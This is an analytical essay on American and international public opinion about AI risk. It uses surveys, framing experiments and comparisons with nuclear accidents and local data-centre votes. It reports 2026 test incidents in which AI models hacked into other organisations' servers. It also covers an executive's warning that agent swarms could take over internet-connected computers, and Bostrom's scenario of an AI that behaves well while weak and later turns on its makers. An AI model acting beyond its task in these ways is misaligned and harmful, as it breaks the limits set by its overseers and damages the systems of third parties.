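*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) gives a weaker hint, from a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 3.99 for "large language models" and 3.75 for "chatbots", even though ChatGPT is a chatbot that runs on a large language model. People may have had clumsy customer-service chatbots in mind, so the difference doesn't show that the technical name alone increased trust.

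### The minds people already see in AI

A description may have little effect if it matches what people already think. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reviews studies of the minds people see in machines. The studies usually distinguish agency, the ability to plan and act, from experience, the ability to feel. In one early study, people rated a social robot's agency between a young chimpanzee's and a five-year-old child's, but rated its experience about the same as a dead person's. In a later study of eight real machines, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the voice assistant Siri, participants rated every machine as having less agency than a frog.

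Americans gave similar answers in a survey reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024). In spring 2023, they gave AI an average of 67 out of 100 for thinking analytically and 37 for having feelings. In a related survey a few weeks later, respondents gave large language models an average of 44 for seeking power and 42 for deciding their own goals. Something that thinks without feeling is already rather alien, and many people seem at least open to the idea that AI wants things. This may be another reason why reading a few paragraphs about autonomy changes so little.

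The questionnaire may have encouraged such answers. Anthis and colleagues defined robots and AIs as "intelligent entities built by humans" and gave virtual copies of human brains as one example. People who had just read that definition might have been more inclined to see a mind in AI than people who had read about photo-sorting software.

### Beliefs about AI minds and support for bans

Between late 2021 and spring 2023, Americans' ratings of AI's ability to think and feel rose by about three to four points out of 100, and the share who thought AI might harm them personally rose from 51% to 59%. Anthis and colleagues report both changes but can't show that one caused the other, because ChatGPT's release in between could have caused both. Answers to another set of questions, such as whether the average robot has consciousness, didn't change significantly.

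In 2023, 69% of Americans supported a ban on sentient AI and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. Bullock and colleagues' analysis relates support for bans to perceived risk and to trust in government, AI companies and the technology itself. It doesn't include people's beliefs about AI's mental abilities, so it provides no evidence that people want bans because they see minds in AI, although the paper's title seems to suggest that it does.

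Bullock and colleagues found a strong link between support for banning AI and perceived risk, measured by agreement that AI may cause extinction or harm people now or in the future. Among people with the same level of trust and similar backgrounds, those who saw one standard deviation more risk supported bans by 0.59 standard deviations more. The link with support for slowing AI down was a little weaker, at 0.49. People may have supported a ban because they had decided AI was dangerous, or they may have disliked AI from the start and agreed with every statement against it. The survey was done at a single time, so it can't show which.

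*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) asked whether an AI with subjective experiences would be more dangerous to humanity than one without. In the May 2024 survey, 59% of the American public said it would and 14% disagreed. Among AI researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed.

In the Corion experiments, by contrast, sentience didn't consistently raise perceived harm. Two differences in method may explain the apparent conflict. The survey asked people to compare the two kinds of AI, while each Corion participant read about only one version. Comparing them draws attention to the difference, and people who have never wondered whether AI has feelings may quickly decide that feelings would make it worse. The survey also asked about the danger from such an AI, whereas Corion participants rated AI in general.

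Support for bans was also much lower in the 2024 survey, in which 31% of the public agreed that governments should ban AI with subjective experience and 41% disagreed. A year earlier, 69% had supported a ban on sentient AI. The gap seems too large to attribute to a change in opinion, and wording probably explains some of it. Anthis and colleagues defined sentience by giving happiness and suffering as examples, while Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues based their definition on having "a single point of view", which sounds more abstract than threatening. The surveys also drew on different people and asked different questions beforehand, so the effect of the definition alone is uncertain.

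### People using AI, or AI acting alone

In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% of Americans worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about autonomous agents. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity.

The most common fear is that people will use AI to do harm. A terrorist, like a hostile AI, has aims and won't stop after one failure, so people can picture a determined enemy without believing that a computer wants anything. Misuse may also be easier to imagine because people know of many cases in which someone used technology to kill and few in which a machine decided to.

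The share who chose autonomous agents over human misuse, 33%, is still large for a danger that was mostly confined to science fiction a few years ago. Because people had to pick one, the result doesn't show how many of the 52% who chose misuse were also worried about agents.

A warning about an alien or autonomous AI therefore addresses the main fear of about a third of Americans. That might limit its appeal, or it might give the warning more room to change minds, because people who worry only about criminals have more to learn about AI agents than those who already fear them.

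### When people understand little

In theory, people who know little about AI should be the easiest to alarm with a threatening description, because they give less weight to what they believed before. This claim about two influences combined can be written as

change in perceived risk = a + b × (little understanding)

where "little understanding" is 1 for people who understand little and 0 for everyone else. Here a is the effect of the description on people who understand AI well, and b is the extra effect on people who don't. The claim is that b is greater than zero. An experiment can estimate b only if it varies the description and also measures understanding.

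The Corion experiments compared descriptions, not people with different levels of understanding, so they weren't designed to test this. Bullock and colleagues describe a closer test by Heinrich and Witko, who found that presenting AI automation as a cause of job losses increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. This is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Perhaps people needed some knowledge to see how automation would affect jobs, or had to believe already that AI could replace workers.

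Heinrich and Witko didn't test this directly, though. A warning about redundancy doesn't make AI seem alien, and people can understand "it has its own goals and you can't turn it off" without knowing how software works. They also measured support for regulation, which depends on people's politics as well as how dangerous they think AI is. A better experiment would combine descriptions of AI as alien or autonomous with a proper test of knowledge.

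Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose the autonomous description has the same average effect as in Experiment 4, but has twice the effect on the half of people who understand less as on the other half. The effects would be about 0.14 standard deviations for them and 0.07 for the others. Researchers would need around 25,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, more than seventeen times as many as Experiment 4 had. If a more frightening text had three times the effect, about 2,800 would be enough.

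Low understanding could also make people react in different directions. In the nanotechnology experiment, newcomers with different values drew opposite conclusions from the same two paragraphs of balanced text. If an "alien" AI sounds terrifying to one newcomer and ridiculous to another, their strong reactions could cancel out in the average. Researchers would need to measure the spread of answers as well as the average.

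### Whether "alien" misleads or informs

Many scholars think that dramatic stories about AI mislead the public. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 academics who work on AI and its future. The academics complained that the best-known stories present AI as either a cure for the world's problems or a superintelligence that takes over. In their view, journalists, science fiction writers and technology companies use these extremes to attract attention, and people learn little about what the technology can do. They wanted more stories about AI's everyday uses and what people might want from it.

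Chubb and colleagues recorded what experts believed about these stories but didn't test what audiences learned from them. The interviews also took place in summer 2020, when AI that could carry out long tasks on its own was much further from everyday life, so the experts' complaints may be less fair now than they were then.

Calling AI "alien" can also obscure the role of the companies that build it, choose what to train it on and decide when to release it, because the word suggests that AI came from somewhere else. Anthis and colleagues mention scholars who argue that blaming a machine distracts from the humans responsible for the harm. A person who thinks of AI as an invader may not ask whether its maker tested it properly.

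The argument for calling AI "alien" is that seeing it as humanlike is also wrong, and the word at least warns people that something can talk like a friend without being one. Chatbots apologise, make jokes and ask how someone's day was, so it is natural to assume that they have ordinary human motives. In 2023, 19% of Americans thought that some existing AI was sentient, and another 39% weren't sure. In 2024, AI researchers' median estimate of the chance that any AI had subjective experience was 1%, compared with 5% among the public.

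"Autonomous" is easier to defend because it describes existing systems. Cars drive themselves through cities, and AI agents browse the web and complete tasks for their users. Leaving this out to avoid alarming people would also mislead them. But the word covers everything from a car that chooses its route to an AI that ignores its owner's instructions. A listener told that an AI can act on its own may assume it will also disobey, much as the Corion participants took feelings as a sign of independence.

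A writer could avoid some of these problems by saying what they mean by "alien". They might mean that engineers can't fully explain why a system gave an answer, or that it makes mistakes no person would make. They might also mean that the system pursues goals nobody gave it, which is a much more serious claim and needs its own evidence. There is little reason to think that being specific would make the writing much less persuasive. Pauketat and colleagues tested "autonomous" and "sentient" rather than "alien", and the description that most consistently raised perceived harm was about what the AI could do.

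Researchers could test whether a particular description misleads people. Participants could read it and then answer factual questions about a real system, such as whether it can act without approval, who can shut it down and whether it remembers earlier conversations. If they answered more accurately than readers of a plainer description, the description informed them, even if it also frightened them. If they were more frightened and less accurate, the scholars' complaint would be justified.

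## Accidents, warnings and news coverage

In an experiment, a few thousand people read one text chosen by researchers. When a reactor melts down or an AI system breaks into another company's servers, millions of people hear about it for weeks from journalists, officials, campaigners and relatives who disagree about what it means. Concern may then rise much further than in experiments, or people may quickly forget the story.

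### How an accident becomes a public issue

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) proposes a four-step explanation for why hazards that specialists consider minor sometimes cause a huge public reaction, while others they consider serious get little attention.

Amplification of a risk starts with an event, such as an accident, a leaked document or a new study. Few people learn of the event first-hand, so everyone else hears about it through what Kasperson and colleagues called amplification stations. These are the journalists, scientists, government agencies, campaign groups and friends who decide which facts to repeat and which to leave out.

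The public's reaction to an accident depends partly on how people interpret it. Slovic pointed out in 1987 that a train crash that kills many people may change little, because people already understand trains. A small accident in an unfamiliar system can cause far more alarm if people take it as a sign of worse to come.

Finally, the reaction has further effects. House prices near the site fall, politicians hold hearings, regulators write new rules, and people start to distrust similar technologies. Journalists report on these effects too, which can start the process again. The same steps can also make a risk seem smaller. Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, causes many lung cancers, but it has no dramatic accidents and few campaigners, so most people rarely hear about it.

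The accident at Three Mile Island shows how an accident can lead to news coverage, public alarm and stricter rules. On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and part of the reactor core melted. Little radiation escaped. Reporters rushed to the area, where officials and the plant's owner gave conflicting accounts. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened in cinemas 12 days earlier. The governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. About 144,000 people left, though the advice didn't cover most of them. Afterwards, regulators tightened the rules for every American reactor, which made new ones more expensive.

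Slovic wrote that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody and was expected to cause few if any cancer deaths, yet had enormous costs for society. Some of those costs probably had other causes, since American utilities had already sharply cut reactor orders as building costs rose and growth in demand for electricity slowed.

The word "amplification" also suggests that journalists and the public distort a correct level of concern. But people who had heard that a meltdown was almost impossible had good reason to reconsider after a partial one. The framework is better at describing reactions than predicting them, because researchers can label a large reaction amplification and a small one attenuation once they know the result.

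### Opinion after three nuclear accidents

CBS News asked Americans several times over more than 30 years whether they approved of building more nuclear power plants.

| Date of poll | Approved |
|---|---|
| 1977 | 69% |
| April 1979, after Three Mile Island | 46% |
| 1986, after Chernobyl | 34% |
| 2008 | 57% |
| March 2011, after Fukushima | 43% |

Support fell by 23 points between the first two polls, but they were almost two years apart, and other pollsters had found support falling before the accident. The 1986 poll followed a much worse disaster, the explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, which killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months and spread radioactive material across Europe. Twenty-two years later, support had recovered to 57%, but by then many people saw nuclear power as a way to limit climate change.

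Europeans also turned against nuclear power after Chernobyl. In a 1990 review of the polls, Ortwin Renn, one of Kasperson's co-authors, reported that opposition rose more in Finland, Greece and Yugoslavia than in Britain and France. In many countries, part of the rise faded within about a year.

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems at Japan's Fukushima plant, and three reactors melted down. Polls on the accident make it easier to compare how quickly opinion recovered.

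| Country and pollster | Share in favour | Before | Soon after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Gallup | Nuclear energy | 57% (early March 2011) | – | 57% (March 2012) |
| Britain, Ipsos MORI | New nuclear plants | 47% (late 2010) | 36% (June 2011) | 50% (December 2011) |
| Japan, WIN-Gallup | Nuclear energy | 62% (recalled afterwards) | 39% (spring 2011) | – |
| 47 countries, WIN-Gallup | Nuclear energy | 57% (recalled afterwards) | 49% (spring 2011) | – |

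British support returned to its old level within nine months. Gallup's American figure was the same a year after the accident as a few days before it, although the CBS News poll suggests that support dropped in between. The WIN-Gallup figures are weaker evidence because the pollsters asked people after the accident what they had thought before it, and people often misremember their old opinions.

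Support for nuclear power took far longer to recover in Japan. In February 2023, a poll by the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* found, for the first time since the accident, a majority (51%) in favour of restarting the country's idle reactors. By then, the war in Ukraine had raised energy prices. Japanese people had also seen towns emptied and reactors shut down, while most Britons had only seen Fukushima on television.

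The political effects and the change in opinion didn't always last equally long. Two weeks after the Fukushima accident, the German state of Baden-Württemberg held an election in which the Greens, who had opposed nuclear power for decades, doubled their vote to 24% and went on to lead a state government for the first time. The national government, which had extended the lives of Germany's reactors only months earlier, passed a law to close them all. When the last three closed in April 2023, 59% of Germans thought it was the wrong decision, according to an Infratest dimap poll. In Sweden, by contrast, several reactors are still running, even though every option in a 1980 referendum, held a year after Three Mile Island, included an eventual end to nuclear power.

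### ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023

The first big rise in concern about AI followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, rather than an accident. On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Its signatories included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. On May 30, hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety. It called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Trippenbach and colleagues consider the statement the most successful attempt up to 2025 to bring AI risk to public attention.

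Pew Research Center (2026) recorded the jump in concern between its surveys of December 2022 and August 2023. All three events came before the second survey, as did the release of GPT-4, AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google and a Hollywood writers' strike that was partly about AI. Pew's figures can't show which of these mattered most.

An earlier poll suggests that the letters can't explain all of the worry about extinction. In January 2023, before either letter was published, Monmouth University found that 55% of Americans were worried that AI could one day threaten the human race's existence, up from 44% in 2015. ChatGPT, then two months old, may have contributed to the increase, but so could many other things over those eight years.

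Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly asked samples of 300 Americans its open question about the causes of human extinction. Answers of "robots" and "computers" count as AI, but "technology" doesn't. It reports that 7% named AI in the first survey, 12% in April 2023, after the pause letter, and 15% a year later. The first rise is only just larger than chance would usually produce in samples this small, and the second could easily be chance. The series therefore shows no clear effect of the extinction statement, despite its wide coverage.

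Concern about AI also lasted longer than British alarm about Fukushima. Pew's figure was no lower in June 2026, three years after the jump. One reason may be that Fukushima gradually dropped out of the British news, while AI companies kept releasing new products and people kept encountering them at work, at school and on their phones. If each encounter renews the worry, continued concern doesn't show that the 2023 headlines had a lasting effect by themselves.

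### The warnings of September 2026

Security incidents in the summer of 2026 started the next big wave of attention. In July, OpenAI disclosed that a combination of its AI models had hacked into the servers of the AI startup Hugging Face during a test. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in early August. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) explains that an AI agent "goes rogue" when it acts beyond the task people gave it. Some observers pointed out that people had disabled some of the safeguards in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

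These incidents became a much bigger political story when people in the industry began to warn about what they might lead to. On September 9, *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher had quit and accused the industry of ignoring the stakes for civilisation as it rushed towards superintelligence. Another Anthropic scientist, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a decade at more than 10%.

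Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for slower development (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*). Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents like those in the Hugging Face incident could seize computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others did. He also wanted democracies to agree on safety standards and then work with authoritarian governments.

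Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that companies should slow down and promised outside evaluators similar access. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) described this as the week when the safety debate reached the wider public, and reported "public and congressional outrage". Critics saw a commercial motive. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued that Amodei was making a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic.

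In Kasperson's terms, the companies' own employees and executives were unusually effective amplification stations. A warning about a product is more surprising when it comes from the person selling it, and journalists could report a resignation as well as a technical account of a security breach. The break-ins killed nobody, but they had the signal value that Slovic described, because people could take them as a preview of what stronger systems might do.

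Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 69% of Americans in an Ipsos poll on September 17–20 said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. People may exaggerate how closely they follow the news, but even half that share would be a large audience for a dispute about AI safety.

Most people also seem to have taken the warnings as sincere. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults in which only 26% thought AI leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt. About two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17% were "almost certain" that it could. The headline's "terrified" goes too far, because someone can see a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity without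 losing sleep or avoiding chatbots.

### How much opinion changed in September

Concern was already high before the warnings, so high figures from September don't show that the warnings raised it. A better test is to compare answers to questions that pollsters asked both before and after the warnings. The table shows two such questions from the same year.

| Question | Before the warnings | In September |
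|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | 55% (March) | 53% |
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August) | 39% |

These results differ in the direction of the change, and both changes are small enough to be due to chance. The September Reuters/Ipsos poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference would be about 4 points (3 × √2), more than the 3-point rise. Reuters could accurately call 39% a record, but the pollsters had been asking the question only since March.

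YouGov's reports suggest a bigger change. YouGov concluded from its September poll with *The Economist* that concerns were "rising quickly", and its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes growing worry in Britain after the same week of warnings. In Pew's October survey, Park also found that more Americans were worried about AI moving too fast.

The polls' results may differ because their questions were about different things. Quinnipiac's repeated question is about daily life, and a warning that agents could take over the internet doesn't change whether AI gives good recipes or writes students' essays. A person could become much more afraid of a catastrophe in September and still give Quinnipiac the same answer as in March. Some of Quinnipiac's other results have been steady too. In March, 76% of people in Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) thought they could trust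 information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever, about the same as in April 2025.

The polls closest to the subject of the warnings don't help much with measuring change, because they have no matching figures from before the warnings. Quinnipiac University Poll asked in September about AI threatening human survival, but its release gives March results for comparison only on the daily-life question. CBS News found, also in September, that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

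Using another pollster's earlier result as the baseline can be badly misleading. A larger share of people thought AI was developing too fast in YouGov's May poll (YouGov, 2026) than in AP-NORC's late September poll. Because the pollsters used different samples and methods, this difference is not evidence that two weeks of warnings about rogue AI reduced concern.

In the Existential Risk Observatory's open question, which shows the clearest rise, the share of people naming AI as a possible cause of extinction rose from 24% in December 2025 to 34% in the latest survey in 2026. With 300 people in each sample, chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than about 7 points. The Observatory tentatively attributes the rise to faster progress in AI and the summer's rogue-agent incidents, which got heavy coverage.

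That 34% compares with only 9% of Britons who named AI in a similar survey in 2024, though the country and the sample are different. People who take paid surveys on Prolific may also see more questions about AI than most Americans do, and the Observatory doesn't put much weight on the exact figure. Even so, AI now seems to come to mind much more easily when people are asked about extinction. They still rarely name it as one of the country's problems, and only 1% named technology on Gallup's open question in September.

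### What a before-and-after poll can't separate

Any change between two polls combines several things:

observed change = effect of the event + effect of everything else that happened + difference due to sampling and wording

Asking a similar sample the same question reduces the differences caused by wording and sampling, but the two polls can't separate the effect of news about rogue agents from the effect of other events. Between August and September 2026, Americans heard about rogue agents, but some also heard about plans for a nearby data centre, lost work to AI or saw a campaign advertisement about AI.

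Concern was also rising in some places before Amodei's essay appeared. Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the share of Australians who thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits grew from 52% in 2024 to 64% in 2026, in a poll taken before the September warnings. If opinion was already becoming more negative, some of any rise in September would have happened without the warnings.

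A comparison group would solve the problem, but it is hard to find one when the news reaches the whole country. The 31% of Americans who hadn't followed the calls for a slowdown may not be a good one, because people who follow AI news probably differed from them before September, for example by being more interested in politics or more worried about AI.

If news breaks halfway through a survey, researchers can compare people who answered the day before with people who answered the day after, when little else has changed. They still have to check that the same kinds of people answered on both days. The Annenberg researchers could also question the people they interviewed twice in 2026 again, which would show whose views changed and whether the changes lasted. Researchers still need experiments to find out why people reacted, for example by comparing an executive's warning with the same warning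 from an unknown academic.

The nuclear polls have the same weakness, but British support for new reactors fell by 11 points in the months after a meltdown and then recovered, so the accident is at least a very plausible cause. The two American AI series changed much less in September, so even a small influence from something else could explain those changes.

### What earlier writers expected

Some people who wrote about dangerous AI before 2023 also predicted how the public would respond. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would take control, as ABC News recalls. He also expected great opposition to intelligent machines, including from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs.

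He was right about the fear, but it spread well beyond intellectuals. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told a reporter that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 around the clock. In the same interview, quoted in the Associated Press's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), he brought up *The Terminator*, a film about killer robots, because "people relate to that". One person can evidently hold both fears and use a film to describe one of them.

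In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a public that grows complacent about AI. In his scenario, early AI systems cause accidents, such as a driverless truck crashing into traffic or a military drone killing civilians. As AI improves, the accidents become rarer, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer and stop listening to those who warned them. Then a highly capable system, which had behaved well only while it was weak, acts against its makers.

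So far, the public hasn't drawn that lesson. AI became much more capable between 2023 and 2026, yet Pew's measure of concern didn't fall, and the most alarming incidents involved some of the most advanced models. Bostrom described one way things could go wrong, though, and didn't claim it was the most likely. A few years without alarming incidents could still make people complacent.

In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that no event would act as a fire alarm for AI, because signs of danger would always be open to dispute. He drew on an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. Only 10% did when they were with two people who were working for the researchers and ignored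 it. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is useful because it makes everyone aware that it's acceptable to leave.

The signs in 2026 were indeed open to dispute. Sceptics could say that engineers had turned off safeguards in some of the July tests, or that executives were advertising how powerful their products were. But Yudkowsky seems to have been too pessimistic about what people would find acceptable to say. The heads of competing AI companies publicly agreed that development should slow down, and in the Politico poll 48% of Americans thought AI was advanced enough to justify pausing it. The essay was also about whether people would act. That part of the prediction has held up better, since companies were still building more powerful systems after September.

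Katja Grace, a researcher who helped found AI Impacts, disagreed with Yudkowsky in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She argued that people often respond to ambiguous dangers without any single alarm, and that concern can grow as evidence and discussion accumulate. The Existential Risk Observatory's series, which rose in every survey over almost four years, fits that account better than the idea that the public is waiting for a signal. The series can't show how much of the rise came from evidence and how much from hearing others talk about AI.

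These predictions are among the ones people still read, so they aren't a fair sample of what everyone expected. The forecast that the public would ignore the danger was wrong if it meant that people wouldn't report concern. But very few voters rank AI as their top issue, so the forecast was closer to the truth as a prediction about priorities.

### Data centres on the ballot

On November 3, 2026, voters did get to act on one part of the AI industry, its data centres. These are warehouses full of computers for training and running AI, and large ones can use as much electricity as a city. CNBC counted 41 measures about them on local ballots in ten states. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that almost all went against the industry, whose only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

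These votes are better evidence of commitment than a poll, since people had to turn out and their votes had consequences. A town that blocks a data centre can lose construction work and tax revenue. But the votes don't show what people think about AI taking over the world. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) lists higher utility bills, water use and air pollution as opponents' reasons, and Reuters also reports objections to noise. People might vote against a data centre because of noise at night even if they love ChatGPT, or for one because it would pay for the local school even if they fear extinction.

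The timing is also evidence that the ballots were not a response to the September warnings. In Annenberg's surveys, opposition to local data centres had already risen sharply between spring and summer. Some voters may have been more willing to reject a project because they disliked AI or distrusted the companies behind it. To find out how many, researchers could describe a proposed building to two groups, with the same noise, power use and water use, and tell one group that it is for AI and the other that it is for storing medical records.

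The places that voted don't represent the whole country either. A measure usually gets onto a local ballot because a developer has proposed something or residents have organised against it, so the results come from towns where the issue was already contentious. People in places with no proposal may have no strong view.

The ballots show how a technology can become a political issue without a catastrophe. A data centre is planned for a specific site, residents can see who wants to build it, and the council or the voters can stop it. Someone worried about rogue AI agents has no comparable local decision to vote on. Research on messaging is consistent with this, since people were more willing to act on threats to jobs and children than on the threat of extinction.

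### AI as a reason to choose a candidate

Someone who rejects a building also won't necessarily choose a senator because of AI. In Jain's poll, even most voters who expected AI to cause extinction didn't rank AI among their top two issues. In a discussion of the results, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would change this.

One of Jain's results suggests that personal experience, such as seeing who is losing work, could also make people care more about AI. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, which the poll's analysts described as the two most exposed to AI. But two industries are too few to show that experience has this effect, and Americans had worried about factory jobs for decades before ChatGPT. Jain's poll also found support for a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income if AI caused widespread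 harm. The journalist Jerusalem Demsas cautioned that voters hadn't thought through what such policies would involve, including how large the payments would be.

After the September warnings, most voters in an October Reuters/Ipsos poll thought that neither the administration nor Congress was taking AI's risks seriously enough, and wanted new regulations (Political Wire, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously*, 2026). In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. Data centres featured in several major races, but none of these results show that anyone changed their vote because of AI.

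The German Greens gained from Fukushima because voters already knew their position on nuclear power and an election was two weeks away. The American midterms came less than two months after the September warnings, but neither party was as well known for a position on AI, and many people trusted neither to handle it. A worried voter who doesn't know which candidate would do more has little reason to base a vote on the issue.

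That could change, because Democrats' and Republicans' views are diverging. In a YouGov poll in August 2023, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023). YouGov found that concern about AI ending humanity has risen sharply since 2023 among liberals but not among conservatives. If both groups heard about the same events, they interpreted them differently or trusted different people to explain them.

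President Trump may be part of the reason. He opposed slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage, and the Associated Press reports that Republicans put more weight than Democrats on competing with other countries. Some Republicans may have taken their view of AI from Trump, while others may have already been concerned about China. Democrats may see more danger in AI partly because they don't trust Trump's government to control it.

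The gap between the parties depends on the question. In YouGov's September poll, they were 24 points apart on whether the risks of AI are very serious. In the Politico poll, 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity, and equal shares of both groups were almost certain that it could. Pausing development was favoured by 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters.

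If Democrats become known as the party of AI regulation, voters worried about AI will have a clearer choice. But most Trump voters also see a moderate or greater danger from AI, and they would have to weigh that concern against what they like about their own party. So far, few voters in either party have ranked AI high enough to make that a difficult decision.
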